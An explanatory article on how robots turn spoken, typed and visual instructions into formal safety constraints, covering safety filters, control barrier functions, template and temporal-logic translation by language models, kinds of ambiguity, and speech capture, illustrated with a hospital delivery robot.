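# Turning words, speech and images into safety constraints for robots, and the ambiguity this introduces

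## What a robot needs from a description

A safety constraint for a robot is a condition on its position, speed or actions that software can check while the robot moves. Engineers have traditionally written these constraints by hand, as distances, regions and speed limits. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed that existing methods assume the constraints are already given in the robot's own coordinates, and therefore often cover little besides collisions.

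People who share a building with a robot describe what they want in a spoken sentence, a typed note or a sign, rather than in coordinates. Software built on large neural networks can now turn many of these descriptions into constraints without an engineer's help. But ordinary descriptions rely on the listener to fill in what the speaker left out, and a robot's software has to fill it in with numbers.

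For example, a hospital delivery robot 0.5 m wide has to cross a room with two beds and a wet-floor sign. The aisle between the beds is 1.8 m wide. A nurse tells the robot, "Stay clear of the bed by the window."

A porter could act on this sentence as it stands, but the robot's controller, the program that sends new commands to the wheels many times a second, cannot. It needs one particular bed, marked as a region on a map, and a distance in metres. It needs an end point for the rule, which might be the end of this trip, the end of the shift or the patient's discharge. It also needs a fallback in case the rule leaves no route, which can easily happen here because a one-metre margin around both beds would block the aisle.

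*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) presents a navigation system for rules of this kind. Its software translates each rule into a form with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum forward speed and a maximum turning speed. The nurse's sentence fills only the first two. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, has to supply a buffer distance that she never mentioned. The form has no field for an end time or a fallback.

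### States, constraints and the safety filter

Control software describes a robot by its *state*, the list of numbers it uses to predict the robot's next movements. Feng and colleagues use four: two floor coordinates, the heading and the forward speed. A constraint rules out some states. The states that satisfy every active constraint make up the *safe set*, and the rest make up the *failure set*. Under a one-metre rule for one bed, the failure set contains every state in which some part of the robot is within a metre of that bed, whatever its heading or speed.

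A robot can be in the safe set now and still be unable to stay there. If it rolls straight at the bed at 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², it needs half a metre to stop. Thirty centimetres from the forbidden zone, it still satisfies the rule, but no command can prevent a violation unless the robot can swerve in time. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore define "safe set" more strictly. They call the states that satisfy the constraints the "constraint set", and use "safe set" for a part of it where some choice of commands can keep the robot indefinitely. In their example of a car on a race track, the safe set shrinks inward from the track's edges as the car's speed rises.

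A *safety filter* sits between the planner and the motors. The planner proposes a nominal command, $u_{\text{nom}}$, and the filter passes on the permitted command that lies closest to it:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the robot staying in the safe set}$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of commands the motors can carry out. If the nominal command is harmless, it is already the closest permitted command, so the filter doesn't change it.

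The difficulty lies in the word "staying", which covers the robot's whole future. A *control barrier function* replaces it with a test on the present moment. It is a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside, and the filter accepts only commands for which

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the rate at which the command would change $h$. On the right, $\alpha$ is a function that equals zero at zero and grows with its argument. The robot's maximum approach speed therefore falls as it nears the boundary and reaches zero there. Suppose $h$ is the distance in metres to the edge of the zone around the bed, and $\alpha(h)$ is $h$ per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 m/s when it is two metres away, and at up to 0.2 m/s when it is twenty centimetres away. The choice of $\alpha$ can also carry meaning. In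 one demonstration with a robot arm holding a cup of water, Brunke and colleagues replaced $h^2$ with $h^2/4$ to express caution, so that the margin could shrink only a quarter as fast.

The figures in metres assume a robot that can change speed instantly. For a robot with real brakes, $h$ must also depend on speed, and Wang and colleagues stress that no formula produces a suitable $h$ for every robot and every constraint. A valid control barrier function always leaves the filter at least one permissible command, but a badly chosen $h$ may leave none. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the optimisation can have no solution when safety requirements conflict with the limits of the motors.

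Nobody can compute $h$ in advance for rules that arrive in words. Feng and colleagues instead use a filter that, at each step, simulates a batch of possible command sequences a short way ahead and scores each by its smallest margin to the failure set. The filter can adopt a new rule while the robot is running, but it gives no formal guarantee that the robot will remain safe indefinitely.

It also leaves open what should happen when the robot cannot get through. In simulations, Feng and colleagues tried two loosely worded rules, one about being extra careful near stairs and one about fruit falling from trees. The robot kept to the rule in all ten runs but reached its goal in only six, running out of time in the other four. In two of those four, the perception software had marked too much of the surroundings as forbidden; in the other two, the filter kept overriding the planner although a route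 existed. A robot that stands still satisfies almost any rule about keeping away, so the designer has to decide separately whether it should stand still in an aisle between two hospital beds.

### From the sentence to the wheels

The nurse's sentence is turned into robot motion in five stages. *Capture* records the input as sound, text or images. *Translation* turns it into a constraint that still contains names, such as "distance to the bed by the window at least 1 m". *Grounding* links each name to a particular object, region or quantity in the robot's surroundings. *Planning* computes a route. *Enforcement*, which the safety filter carries out, corrects the commands as the robot drives.

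Language models do most of the translating. They generate text one fragment at a time, using the probabilities of the possible continuations, and they produce a formula or a completed form the same way they produce ordinary prose. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on robots that follow instructions, Quartey (2026) points out that an output's probability does not prove that it preserves the speaker's meaning.

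Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text or image coordinates. Such a model could read the wet-floor sign and propose a rule about the floor around it. Grounding often relies on open-vocabulary segmentation, which marks the pixels that match a free-text description, such as "hospital bed", without a fixed list of object classes. In Feng and colleagues' system, this step finds roughly the right area but draws coarse edges. A second segmentation program therefore draws accurate outlines, and the system keeps only those that overlap sufficiently with the text match. A depth camera measures the distance to each marked pixel. The software uses these distances to build the object's footprint on the floor map, and the footprint plus the buffer becomes the failure set.

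All of this can succeed without picking out one bed, since both beds match "bed". Quartey counts a task as grounded only once the instruction's expressions are connected to the relevant objects and conditions, so correctly detecting the category is not enough. Feng and colleagues list ambiguous instructions, missed detections and drift in the robot's estimate of its own position as causes of a wrong safe set, which the filter enforces as strictly as a correct one.

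Some newer work merges stages. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a learned filter that takes both the camera image and the written rule as input. Merging stages leaves fewer places for information to get lost, but such a filter need not produce an explicit constraint that a nurse or an engineer could inspect.

### Five problems that share one name

Researchers have used "ambiguity" for much of what can go wrong in turning a sentence into a map, even though these problems need different remedies. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) found contradictory definitions across the field. Some authors treat ambiguity and uncertainty as the same thing, others count missing information as ambiguity, and vagueness is often left out.

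A description is *ambiguous*, in the narrower sense, when it has two or more distinct readings that would make the robot act differently. If both beds are by the window, the nurse's phrase fits either one, and each requires a different route. The robot can resolve the ambiguity by asking the nurse which bed was meant.

The nurse's words would be harmless in a room with a single bed, so for a robot it is practical to count the scene as a source of ambiguity. A linguist might object that no word in her sentence has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes take "Jane's sister will come to visit" to be ambiguous when Jane has several sisters, but that theorists often prefer to separate ambiguity from related phenomena. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) uses the broader sense, defining ambiguity by the scene and the task as well as the text. It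 also covers instructions in which only the verb is unclear, such as "deal with the cup", which could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away.

The word "clear" has a different defect. It is *vague*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines as having borderline cases. A robot ten centimetres from the mattress is not clear of the bed, and one three metres away is. At seventy centimetres, competent speakers may disagree, and the nurse may have no figure in mind. If asked, she might answer "just not too close", and no sensor measures what "clear" means. The designer or the hospital has to set a distance based on what could go wrong beside that bed.

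The sentence doesn't say how long the rule lasts, so there is no vague word to make more precise. This is *underspecification*, the omission of something the robot needs. The nurse can supply the answer if she is still in the room. Otherwise, the robot needs a default that the designer chose beforehand.

*Recognition error* occurs before the robot interprets the instruction. For example, the speech software might turn the nurse's "stay clear of the bed" into "stay near the bed". A better microphone, a quieter room or reading the sentence back to the nurse would help. Recognition error is better treated separately from ambiguity, although Sun and colleagues class speech garbled by passing noise as a kind of ambiguity. The transcript in this example has only one reading, which is wrong, so a planner that receives only the transcript has no competing readings to detect.

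The last problem is the robot's *ignorance of the scene*. A curtain may hide the second bed, in which case the software finds one bed and no ambiguity. Moving the camera solves this. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) distinguishes evidence that another view can supply from intentions that only the user can supply. Liu and Yang tested four methods in nine tabletop scenarios, using a camera on a robot arm. One method guessed from the first view, two asked the user questions from that same view, and the fourth could also move the camera. When the target was in view but hard to tell apart from its neighbours, both questioning methods used the user's answers to find it. In the two scenarios where the target lay outside the first view, only the method that could move the camera selected it. Each method had one trial per scenario, which is too few for a success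 rate, but the reason for the failures is clear, since a question about the visible objects cannot reveal one that the camera has never recorded.

One instruction can have several of these defects at once. Sun and colleagues give the example "Move closer to the table", said in a room with several tables. The robot does not know which table is meant or how close to get. The nurse's sentence is ambiguous in the same way, and if she said which bed she meant, the robot would still not know the distance.

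### Checking the plan and checking the constraint

Suppose the software picks the wrong bed and draws a one-metre zone around it. The planner finds a route outside the zone, and a checking program correctly confirms that every point on the route satisfies the constraint. The robot then drives too close to the bed the nurse meant.

Engineers call the check on the plan *verification*. It compares two formal objects, and software can often do it exactly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that the guarantees from verification hold only relative to the specification and a model of the system. The check on the constraint is called *validation*, and it compares a formal object with what a person had in mind. A constraint can also fail validation because the room has changed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, warns that a formally valid plan can miss the user's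 intention when assumptions about the surroundings do not hold. Those assumptions would fail if, for example, a porter had moved the beds since the robot made its map.

The difference is easy to overlook when the output is well-formed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, reports that more than 90% of machine translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, are syntactically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% are correct in meaning. When the meaning is wrong, every later check gives false assurance because it relies on a mistaken specification. The survey took these figures from earlier studies of PDDL alone, so they can't be used to estimate accuracy for newer models or for a short form like the one Feng and colleagues use.

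Showing the constraint to a person is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of rules for a team in a simulated game of capture the flag, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. In each of 30 cases, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some obedient plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules. They were right 45% of the time on average, where guessing would score about 33%. They also leaned towards approval, so they were right more often than not when the rules guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than not when the rules permitted a defeat. Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants preferred it. Participants familiar with formal methods scored better, but they were about as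 confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Siu and colleagues do not apply these figures directly to working robots, because users of those robots would probably have some sense of how often the system's rules are sound and would face worse consequences for a mistake. People's tendency to approve rules is still worrying, because it leads them to miss the ones that permit harm. The researchers propose exploring three aids: rewriting specifications in equivalent forms that are easier to use, asking people which of several specifications is valid, and showing example behaviour next to each rule. The nurse, for example, could see two maps, each with a shaded zone around a different bed and the route the robot would take.

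## Translating a written rule into a formal constraint

Most software that translates written rules into formal constraints for robots uses either templates or temporal logic. A *template* is a form with fixed fields, such as an object and a distance. A *temporal logic formula* joins simple true-or-false statements with operators such as "always" and "until".

Templates suit rules about where a robot may go and how fast, provided the rule applies continuously until it is withdrawn. "Stay clear of the bed by the window" is such a rule if the nurse or a default ends it. Temporal logic suits rules that depend on order, conditions or deadlines. Suppose a cleaner tells the same hospital robot, "Do not enter the ward until the floor is dry." A template could record the ward as a forbidden region, but if it had no field for the "until" condition, the robot would stay out even after the floor dried.

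### Filling in a form

Feng and colleagues sort rules into three classes. *Spatial exclusion* rules keep the robot out of a region, out from under an object, or at a distance from it. *Kinematic modulation* rules limit the robot's speed everywhere or in certain contexts, such as on carpet. *Abstract intent* rules give only an aim, such as being quiet around a bed, and the language model has to work out which exclusion zone or speed limit would achieve it.

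The tests used GPT-4o as the language model. Its prompt describes the form and the robot's capabilities, gives a few worked examples, and tells the model to ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous or conflicts with another. The system adds the completed form to a list of active rules. Translation runs separately from the control loop, so a slow reply from the model doesn't delay commands to the wheels.

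The software then computes each rule's margin to the failure set, which is positive while the robot satisfies the rule. Let $d$ be the distance from the robot's centre to the object's footprint on the floor map and $b$ the buffer. Let $v$ and $\omega$ be the forward and turning speeds, with $v_{\max}$ and $\omega_{\max}$ the limits on the form. The margins are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{exclusion:}\quad & d - b\\
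\text{speed:}\quad & \min(v_{\max}-v,\ \omega_{\max}-\omega)\\
\text{intent:}\quad & \max\bigl(d-b,\ \min(v_{\max}-v,\ \omega_{\max}-\omega)\bigr)
\end{aligned}
$$

The minimum makes the robot respect both speed limits. The maximum lets it satisfy an intent rule either by staying outside the buffer or by moving slowly inside it. When several rules are active, the software uses the smallest margin, so breaking any one of them puts the robot in the failure set.

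For the nurse's rule, suppose the language model picks the right bed and a buffer of 1 m. Halfway across the 1.8 m aisle, the robot's centre is 0.9 m from each bed and the margin is −0.1 m, so the robot may not drive down the middle. Feng and colleagues' simpler filter intervenes when the predicted margin falls to 0.25 m, which is the radius of their simulated robot and half the width of the hospital robot. The robot's centre must stay more than 1.25 m from the window bed and more than 0.25 m from the other, which leaves a lane 0.3 m wide. A buffer of 1.3 m would close that lane, and the robot could not make its delivery. If the software applied the rule to both beds, any buffer of 0.65 m or more would close the aisle.

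For example, the rule "Go slowly near the bed by the window" could have a buffer of 1 m and limits of 0.3 m/s and 0.5 rad/s. A robot 0.8 m from the bed, moving at 0.2 m/s and turning at 0.1 rad/s, has a distance margin of −0.2 and a speed margin of 0.1. It obeys the rule because the larger margin is positive. If it moves at 0.5 m/s in the same spot, both margins are −0.2 and it breaks the rule. At 1.4 m from the bed, the robot is outside the buffer and may move at 0.5 m/s.

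These formulas subtract the buffer from the distance only. As printed, Feng and colleagues' version subtracts it from the whole margin, which means subtracting metres from metres per second. The slow robot in the example would then score 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and count as breaking a rule it obeys. Their printed speed formula also has no distance term, so it would slow the robot everywhere. A rule about moving slowly *near* something needs the combined formula. The simulation results for such rules are good enough to suggest that the software handles both points better than the printed equations do.

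Feng and colleagues tested the translation step by giving GPT-4o twelve instructions five times each. It produced a correct constraint in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, which is better than producing a wrong constraint without warning. But twelve instructions are too few to show that such errors are rare, and a rule like "stay away from chairs" has no correct distance to score the output against.

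They then ran the whole system in simulated homes, gardens and public rooms, with noise-free sensors and five 35-second runs per rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | Runs | Kept the rule | Ran out of time: forbidden area too large | Ran out of time: filter kept overriding the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zone | Avoid the swimming pool | 20 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Beneath an object | Avoid going beneath the table | 25 | 100% | 0% | 8% |
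| Buffer distance | Keep 0.25 m from cars | 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Speed | Move slowly on the carpet | 30 | 93% | 3% | 0% |
| Combination | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 15 | 93% | 13% | 7% |
| Abstract intent | Be extra careful near stairs | 10 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The robot both kept the rule and reached its goal in 92% of runs for rules about going beneath objects and 73% for combinations. The perfect safety score for intent rules shows only that the robot obeyed a formalised version of the rule. No agreed distance or speed counts as "extra careful", so a person watching might still have found the robot careless.

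The form has no field for "beneath" either, so the software projects the tabletop onto the floor map and forbids the area it covers. This works as long as that area closely matches the tabletop. Feng and colleagues compared their system with Safe-Lang, an earlier method that marks objects with boxes. Oversized forbidden areas stopped Safe-Lang from finishing in 45% of the exclusion-zone runs and 16% of the "beneath" runs. In an office demonstration with a real robot and the rule "Don't go under the standing desk", Safe-Lang again ran out of time. With a filter that checked only for collisions, the robot tried to take the shortcut under the desk, and with Feng and colleagues' system it went around. The constraint can therefore be wrong even when every field in the form is right, because the outline of the object comes from perception.

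### Three versions of "until"

Temporal logic starts from *atomic propositions*, statements that are true or false at each moment. The cleaner's rule needs two: $\mathit{ward}$, "the robot is in the ward", and $\mathit{dry}$, "the floor is dry". A *trace* records which propositions hold at each step of a run. Linear temporal logic, the version most robot translators use, evaluates a formula on a whole trace with these operators:

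- $\Box p$ ("always $p$") holds if $p$ is true at every step.
- $\Diamond p$ ("eventually $p$") holds if $p$ is true at some step.
- $p\ \mathcal{U}\ q$ ("$p$ until $q$") holds if $q$ is true at some step and $p$ is true at every step before it.

The formulas below also use $\neg$ for "not", $\wedge$ for "and", $\vee$ for "or" and $\rightarrow$ for "if … then".

The operator $\mathcal{U}$ is a *strong* until, because it requires $q$ to happen. A *weak* until, $p\ \mathcal{W}\ q$, drops that requirement and also accepts traces in which $p$ simply holds for ever. It is shorthand for $(p\ \mathcal{U}\ q) \vee \Box p$. "Do not enter the ward until the floor is dry" now has at least three translations:

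$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{strong until:}\quad & \neg \mathit{ward}\ \mathcal{U}\ \mathit{dry}\\
\text{weak until:}\quad & \neg \mathit{ward}\ \mathcal{W}\ \mathit{dry}\\
\text{whenever wet, stay out:}\quad & \Box(\neg \mathit{dry} \rightarrow \neg \mathit{ward})
\end{aligned}
$$

On an ordinary morning they agree. Two less ordinary ones separate them.

| What happens | Strong until | Weak until | Whenever wet, stay out |
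|---|---|---|---|
| The floor dries and stays dry; the robot then enters | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| The floor never dries; the robot waits outside for ever | broken | satisfied | satisfied |
| The floor dries and someone wets it again; the robot then enters | satisfied | satisfied | broken |

The strong until adds a requirement that the floor eventually dry to what was only a prohibition. The robot can't dry the floor, so a planner that has to guarantee the formula will find no plan unless its model of the ward guarantees that the floor will dry. The robot's operators would see planning fail without an explanation. The strong version is also hard to monitor, because no finite log of a robot waiting outside can prove the formula broken when the floor might still dry later.

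The weak until avoids this, but it stops restricting the robot once the floor has been dry for a moment. A monitoring program for it needs three states: waiting, released and failed. The program starts in "waiting", moves to "failed" if the robot enters while the floor is wet, and moves to "released" the first time the floor is dry. It never leaves "released", so the robot may then enter at any time, even if the cleaner has just mopped again. If the floor was already dry when the cleaner spoke, the rule lapses immediately.

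The cleaner most likely means the last of the three formulas, but that one has a problem too. If someone mops while the robot is inside, the robot breaks the rule without moving, and can comply only by driving out across the wet floor. The cleaner used the word "enter", so a closer translation would forbid crossing the threshold while the floor is wet, and someone would have to decide separately what a robot already inside should do.

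Published systems differ over which "until" to use. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use the strong form for their "avoid until" pattern and note that its counterpart in a standard 1999 collection of specification patterns uses the weak form. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, use both. They use the strong until to translate an instruction not to pick up a pie before putting fish in the fridge, so the robot must put the fish away at some point. In their appendices, they translate sentences of the same form with the weak until, under which the robot could leave both the fish and the pie alone. An engineer who moves a rule from one system to another could therefore change its meaning even if the English wording stays the same.

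### How software learned to write the formulas

Older translation programs accepted only a restricted form of English or matched sentences against hand-written patterns. Training a neural network to translate less restricted sentences requires many examples of sentences paired with formulas, and few people can write these pairs.

*NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to produce pairs of English sentences and formulas. A program generated random formulas, GPT-3 described each in English, and human annotators corrected descriptions that didn't match. Together with material from two earlier datasets, this gave about 28,000 pairs. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, which adds time windows to the operators. For example, $\Box_{[0,20]}\neg\mathit{ward}$ means that the robot must stay out of the ward for the next twenty time units. The paper also *lifted* the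 sentences, replacing phrases such as "the floor is dry" with placeholders like "prop_1", so that the network had to learn only the logical structure, which varies little between domains such as hospitals and email programs.

Chen and colleagues scored each translation as entirely right or wrong. Their best network got 97.5% right on sentences written with GPT-3's help, but 90.1% on sentences from volunteers who knew about robot tasks. Its error rate was about four times as high on the volunteers' sentences, which are closer to what a robot would hear. Changing the notation had a larger effect. The same network got only 73.1% right on the GPT-3-assisted sentences when it had to write each operator before the statements it joins, instead of following the order an English speaker would use.

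Yang and colleagues' Safety Chip, from the same year, used such formulas as constraints. A person states a rule in English, GPT-4 translates it into a formula with the help of a few examples in its prompt, and an expert checks the result. Software converts the formula into a monitor like the three-state one above and blocks any action that would violate the formula. The robot's planner, which is also a language model, then receives an explanation and tries again.

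Yang and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. When the planner only read the rules in English, it followed them in 56% of runs. With the monitor and unchecked translations, it followed them in 84% of runs in a test limited to moving between four rooms, and in 94% in a test that also involved handling objects. With expert-checked formulas, it followed them in every run of both tests. Unchecked translations also reduced task success, which was 76% in the four-room test compared with 98% after checking, because the monitor can block a harmless plan if it has the wrong rule.

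The perfect score therefore depends on a human who can recognise a wrong formula. Yang and colleagues state this assumption and cite evidence that even experts find formulas easier to check than to write. However, the participants in Siu, Leahy and Mann's capture-the-flag study were not good at judging formulas.

More recent methods restrict what the translator can write. English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, do this in both the lifting and translation steps. For lifting, earlier systems asked a language model to copy the sentence with placeholders in it. Such models tend to smooth the wording as they copy, and English and colleagues show one dropping the word "eventually". Their system instead uses a network that only labels each word with a number, zero for ordinary words and the same number for all words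 that refer to the same thing. It can't rewrite the sentence, and it can link "it" or "there" to an earlier phrase. For translation, the system uses a grammar of temporal logic to rule out symbols that can't legally come next. The translation network then chooses among at most 20 symbols, compared with about 32,000 for a similar network without the grammar.

With 2,000 training examples, this system got between 99.1% and 99.9% of sentences right on three standard datasets. The datasets contain roughly 2,000 to 11,000 sentences each, but only 39, 142 and 188 distinct formulas, so a high score mostly shows that the network can tell which of a few familiar formulas a sentence expresses. When English and colleagues trained on two datasets and tested on the third, accuracy was between 21% and 63%. Unfamiliar sentences explain at most part of the drop, because in those experiments the system also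 scored only 48% to 73% on the datasets it had trained on. It still beat NL2TL in every comparison.

Schön and colleagues' translator answers multiple-choice questions about the sentence instead of generating text, and a fixed program assembles the formula from the answers. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough: whether the sentence requires a visit, to which place, whether it forbids a place, and which one. A small neural network with about 400 million parameters answers all the questions at once. When a rule's conditions are nested too deeply for any fixed list of questions, a variant builds the formula from the outermost operator inwards, choosing a symbol for each gap.

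The translator is small enough to run on a robot without a network connection. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, it took about a second per sentence for rules that a fixed list covers. Schön and colleagues compared it with small language models they had trained on the same data and with two of the strongest commercial models.

| Test sentences | Question-based translator | Best small language model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
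|---|---|---|---|---|
| 678 instructions with numbered places and objects | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| 1,992 sentences with formula shapes absent from training | 66.3% | 52.2% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| 599 commands for a mine rover | 95.4% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

The 678 instructions come from the test data for ConformalNL2LTL, a translator with a statistical guarantee on its error rate. A translation counts as accurate here if it is logically equivalent to a reference formula, meaning that exactly the same traces satisfy both, even if they are written differently. This is fairer than comparing symbols, but the reference formula is one annotator's reading. If the annotator chose a strong until for a sentence like the cleaner's, a translation with a weak until would count as wrong.

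Schön and colleagues split accuracy into two factors. Let $E$ be the event that the translator's range of possible outputs includes a formula equivalent to the intended one. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(E)\cdot P(\text{correct}\mid E) \le P(E)$$

In the first test, the questions could produce an equivalent of 674 of the 678 reference formulas, so $P(E)$ is about 99.4%. Almost all of the errors came from wrong answers to the questions, and adding more questions would not have helped. In the nested test, a translator trained only on the original sentences scored 44.1%. In the run that Schön and colleagues examined, 96% of the errors had the wrong arrangement of operators, which means the translator had put the parts of the sentence together incorrectly.

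Poor translation can also limit a whole robot system. In *T³ Planner*, Li and Zhao (2025) reran AutoTAMP, an earlier system that translates an instruction into a formula and plans from it. They used GPT-4o as the translator and traced most of the failures to translation. In their own planner, a language model proposes the route and the formula is used only to check it. People verified the formulas in the test set, so correct translation depended on them rather than on the robot.

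### How the meaning gets lost

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes a translator makes. None of these studies separately counts errors involving "unless", "except" or quantifiers, or measures how much an invented distance differs from the one a person would want, so we don't know how often each kind of error occurs. But the logic and the studies' own examples show how these errors arise.

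"Not" can attach to the wrong part of a sentence. "Never be in the ward" is $\Box\neg\mathit{ward}$. If the "not" is placed before the "always" ($\Box$), the formula becomes $\neg\Box\mathit{ward}$, "do not always be in the ward", which a robot satisfies by stepping outside once. Combinations cause a milder version of the problem. In Schön and colleagues' first test, one reference formula forbids picking up a certain bottle at a certain house. With their list of questions, the translator can forbid the house or the bottle but not the two together, so the closest available formulas are all stricter than the instruction. A rule that is too strict is at least usually noticeable, because the robot stops doing things it should do. Negation also causes a separate problem in models that match text to pictures.

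The rule "Stay out of the ward unless a nurse calls you" leaves unclear how long a call permits the robot to be inside. With a weak until, $\neg\mathit{ward}\ \mathcal{W}\ \mathit{called}$, a single call lets the robot enter at any later time. With $\Box(\mathit{ward}\rightarrow\mathit{called})$, the robot can be inside only while the call is active, so it would have to leave when the nurse hangs up. The nurse probably means one visit per call, which neither formula expresses. People also often hear "unless" as an instruction to come when called, but both formulas allow the robot to ignore the call.

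One of Li and Zhao's test instructions is to visit each room once, "except for the Bedroom and Living Room", within 30 seconds. The exception might mean that the robot need not visit those two rooms or that it must not enter them. If the only way to the kitchen is through the living room, the robot can follow the instruction only on the first reading. "Once" is also ambiguous, since it could mean at least once or exactly once.

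The two target forms handle quantifiers such as "all", "any" and "every" differently. Linear temporal logic has no variables that range over objects, so "stay away from beds" becomes a list with one proposition per known bed. If a porter wheels in another bed after the translation, the formula doesn't cover it. A template with "bed" in its object field does, if the perception software keeps looking for beds and finds the new one. Linear temporal logic also has no counter. Yang and colleagues include rules such as visiting a hallway at most three times, and the formula for such a rule has to spell out each arrival and departure with nested untils. A translator can easily lose one level of nesting and allow one visit too many or too few.

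An invented number is the hardest of these errors to spot, because it looks like any other number. In a template, it is visible in the buffer field. A temporal logic formula can contain the proposition $\mathit{near\_bed}$ without a number, but the program that decides at each moment whether the robot is near the bed still needs a threshold, which a person checking the formula won't see.

Translation can lose part of a rule, as when the language model dropped "eventually" while copying a sentence. A template with no field for "while" loses the condition in "slow down in the corridor while the floor is wet". The robot then either slows down even when the corridor is dry or, if the model discards the whole rule, drives at full speed when it is wet. Schön and colleagues' translator can also lose a whole rule. If the network's answers select no pattern, the program outputs the formula "true",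 which every possible trace satisfies. They describe this choice as arbitrary, made only so that every output is well formed. None of their test sentences calls for that formula, so a robot could treat it as a sign of failure and ask for clarification, but only if its software checks for it.

Experts make these mistakes too. One of the worked examples in Yang and colleagues' prompt pairs the sentence "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that reverses the order, forbidding the robot from picking up A until it has been to B. The next example, "pick up A before going to B", means nearly the same thing and has the right formula. The reversed formula uses the right operator, objects and number of parts, so the error is easy to miss.

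### Why valid syntax is not enough

Grammar-forced and question-based translators guarantee that every output is a well-formed formula. This is useful because a planner can't use a formula with a missing bracket, but software could have caught such errors anyway. The translators can still produce a well-formed formula that misstates the original rule, which software can't detect.

The arithmetic of the grammar mask shows why. At each step, a network gives every possible symbol $a$ a score $z_a$, and the symbol's probability $p(a)$ is proportional to $e^{z_a}$. The mask sets the probability of illegal symbols to zero and rescales the others. For any two legal symbols $a$ and $b$, the new probabilities $p'$ satisfy

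$$\frac{p'(a)}{p'(b)} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_b}} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

Masking illegal symbols doesn't change the relative odds of the legal ones. Suppose the network has written $\neg\mathit{ward}$ and gives the strong until three times the probability of the weak until. Both are legal at that point, so the ratio is still three to one after masking. The same holds for $\mathit{ward}$ against $\mathit{corridor}$, or for "dry" against "wet". English and colleagues also apply the mask during training, which improves accuracy because training then focuses on telling legal symbols apart. But that improvement comes from better learning, and the grammar never compares the formula with the sentence.

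In a benchmark, standard software can check a formula's meaning by deciding whether it is equivalent to a reference formula. A working robot has no reference formula, but it can translate the sentence several times, or with different models, and compare the results. Schön and colleagues used a related check on their training data. A language model paraphrased each sentence, a separate call to the same model translated the paraphrase back into a formula, and they kept the paraphrase only if that formula was equivalent to the original. Of 7,780 paraphrases, 7,488 passed. Such agreement is only moderate evidence that a translation is correct, since a model that misreads "unless" once may misread it the same way every time.

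Disagreement between candidate formulas is more informative, because when two formulas are not equivalent, software can find a trace, or sequence of events, that satisfies one and breaks the other. For the wet floor, the robot could describe the trace to the cleaner without showing any logic, by asking, "If the floor dries and someone mops it again before I get there, may I go in?"

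## Taking a rule by voice

The translators described so far all start from text. If the nurse or the cleaner speaks a rule, speech recognition software must first transcribe it. The translator then treats any incorrectly transcribed word as part of the rule.

### From microphone to text

The software first has to detect that someone is speaking. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (Oh, Jung and Kim, 2025) describes a robot arm that takes three spoken Korean commands and filters out sound below a fixed −40 dB. A higher threshold would miss a nurse who speaks quietly, and a lower one would let in televisions and corridor conversations. Missing a safety rule is usually worse than letting in noise, because the robot drives on while the nurse assumes it has the rule. Some robots also wait for a *wake word*, such as their own name. This keeps out conversation, but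 the recogniser can miss the wake word too.

Next, the software has to decide when the speaker has finished, usually by waiting for a silence of a set length. If the nurse says "Stay clear of the bed", glances up, and adds "by the window", a short limit cuts off the last three words. The remaining words still form a complete rule, but it covers both beds and could close the aisle. A long limit delays every command. Oh and colleagues' system instead sends the recogniser one-second pieces of audio, which suits single-word commands but would split a longer rule.

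Transcription can run on the robot or on an online service. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compares the two. An onboard recogniser responds in a predictable time, works without a network and keeps the audio private, but it needs enough computing power on the robot. An online service can use a much larger model, but its delay depends on the connection. Many designs combine them and handle simple commands onboard. A hospital robot should handle "stop" onboard, since it may lose its connection in a lift or a basement.

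The software may also need to work out who is speaking. This means separating the voices in a recording, because otherwise a visitor's words can end up in the nurse's rule. It also means matching the speaker's voice to a known member of staff, so that other people within earshot can't change the rules.

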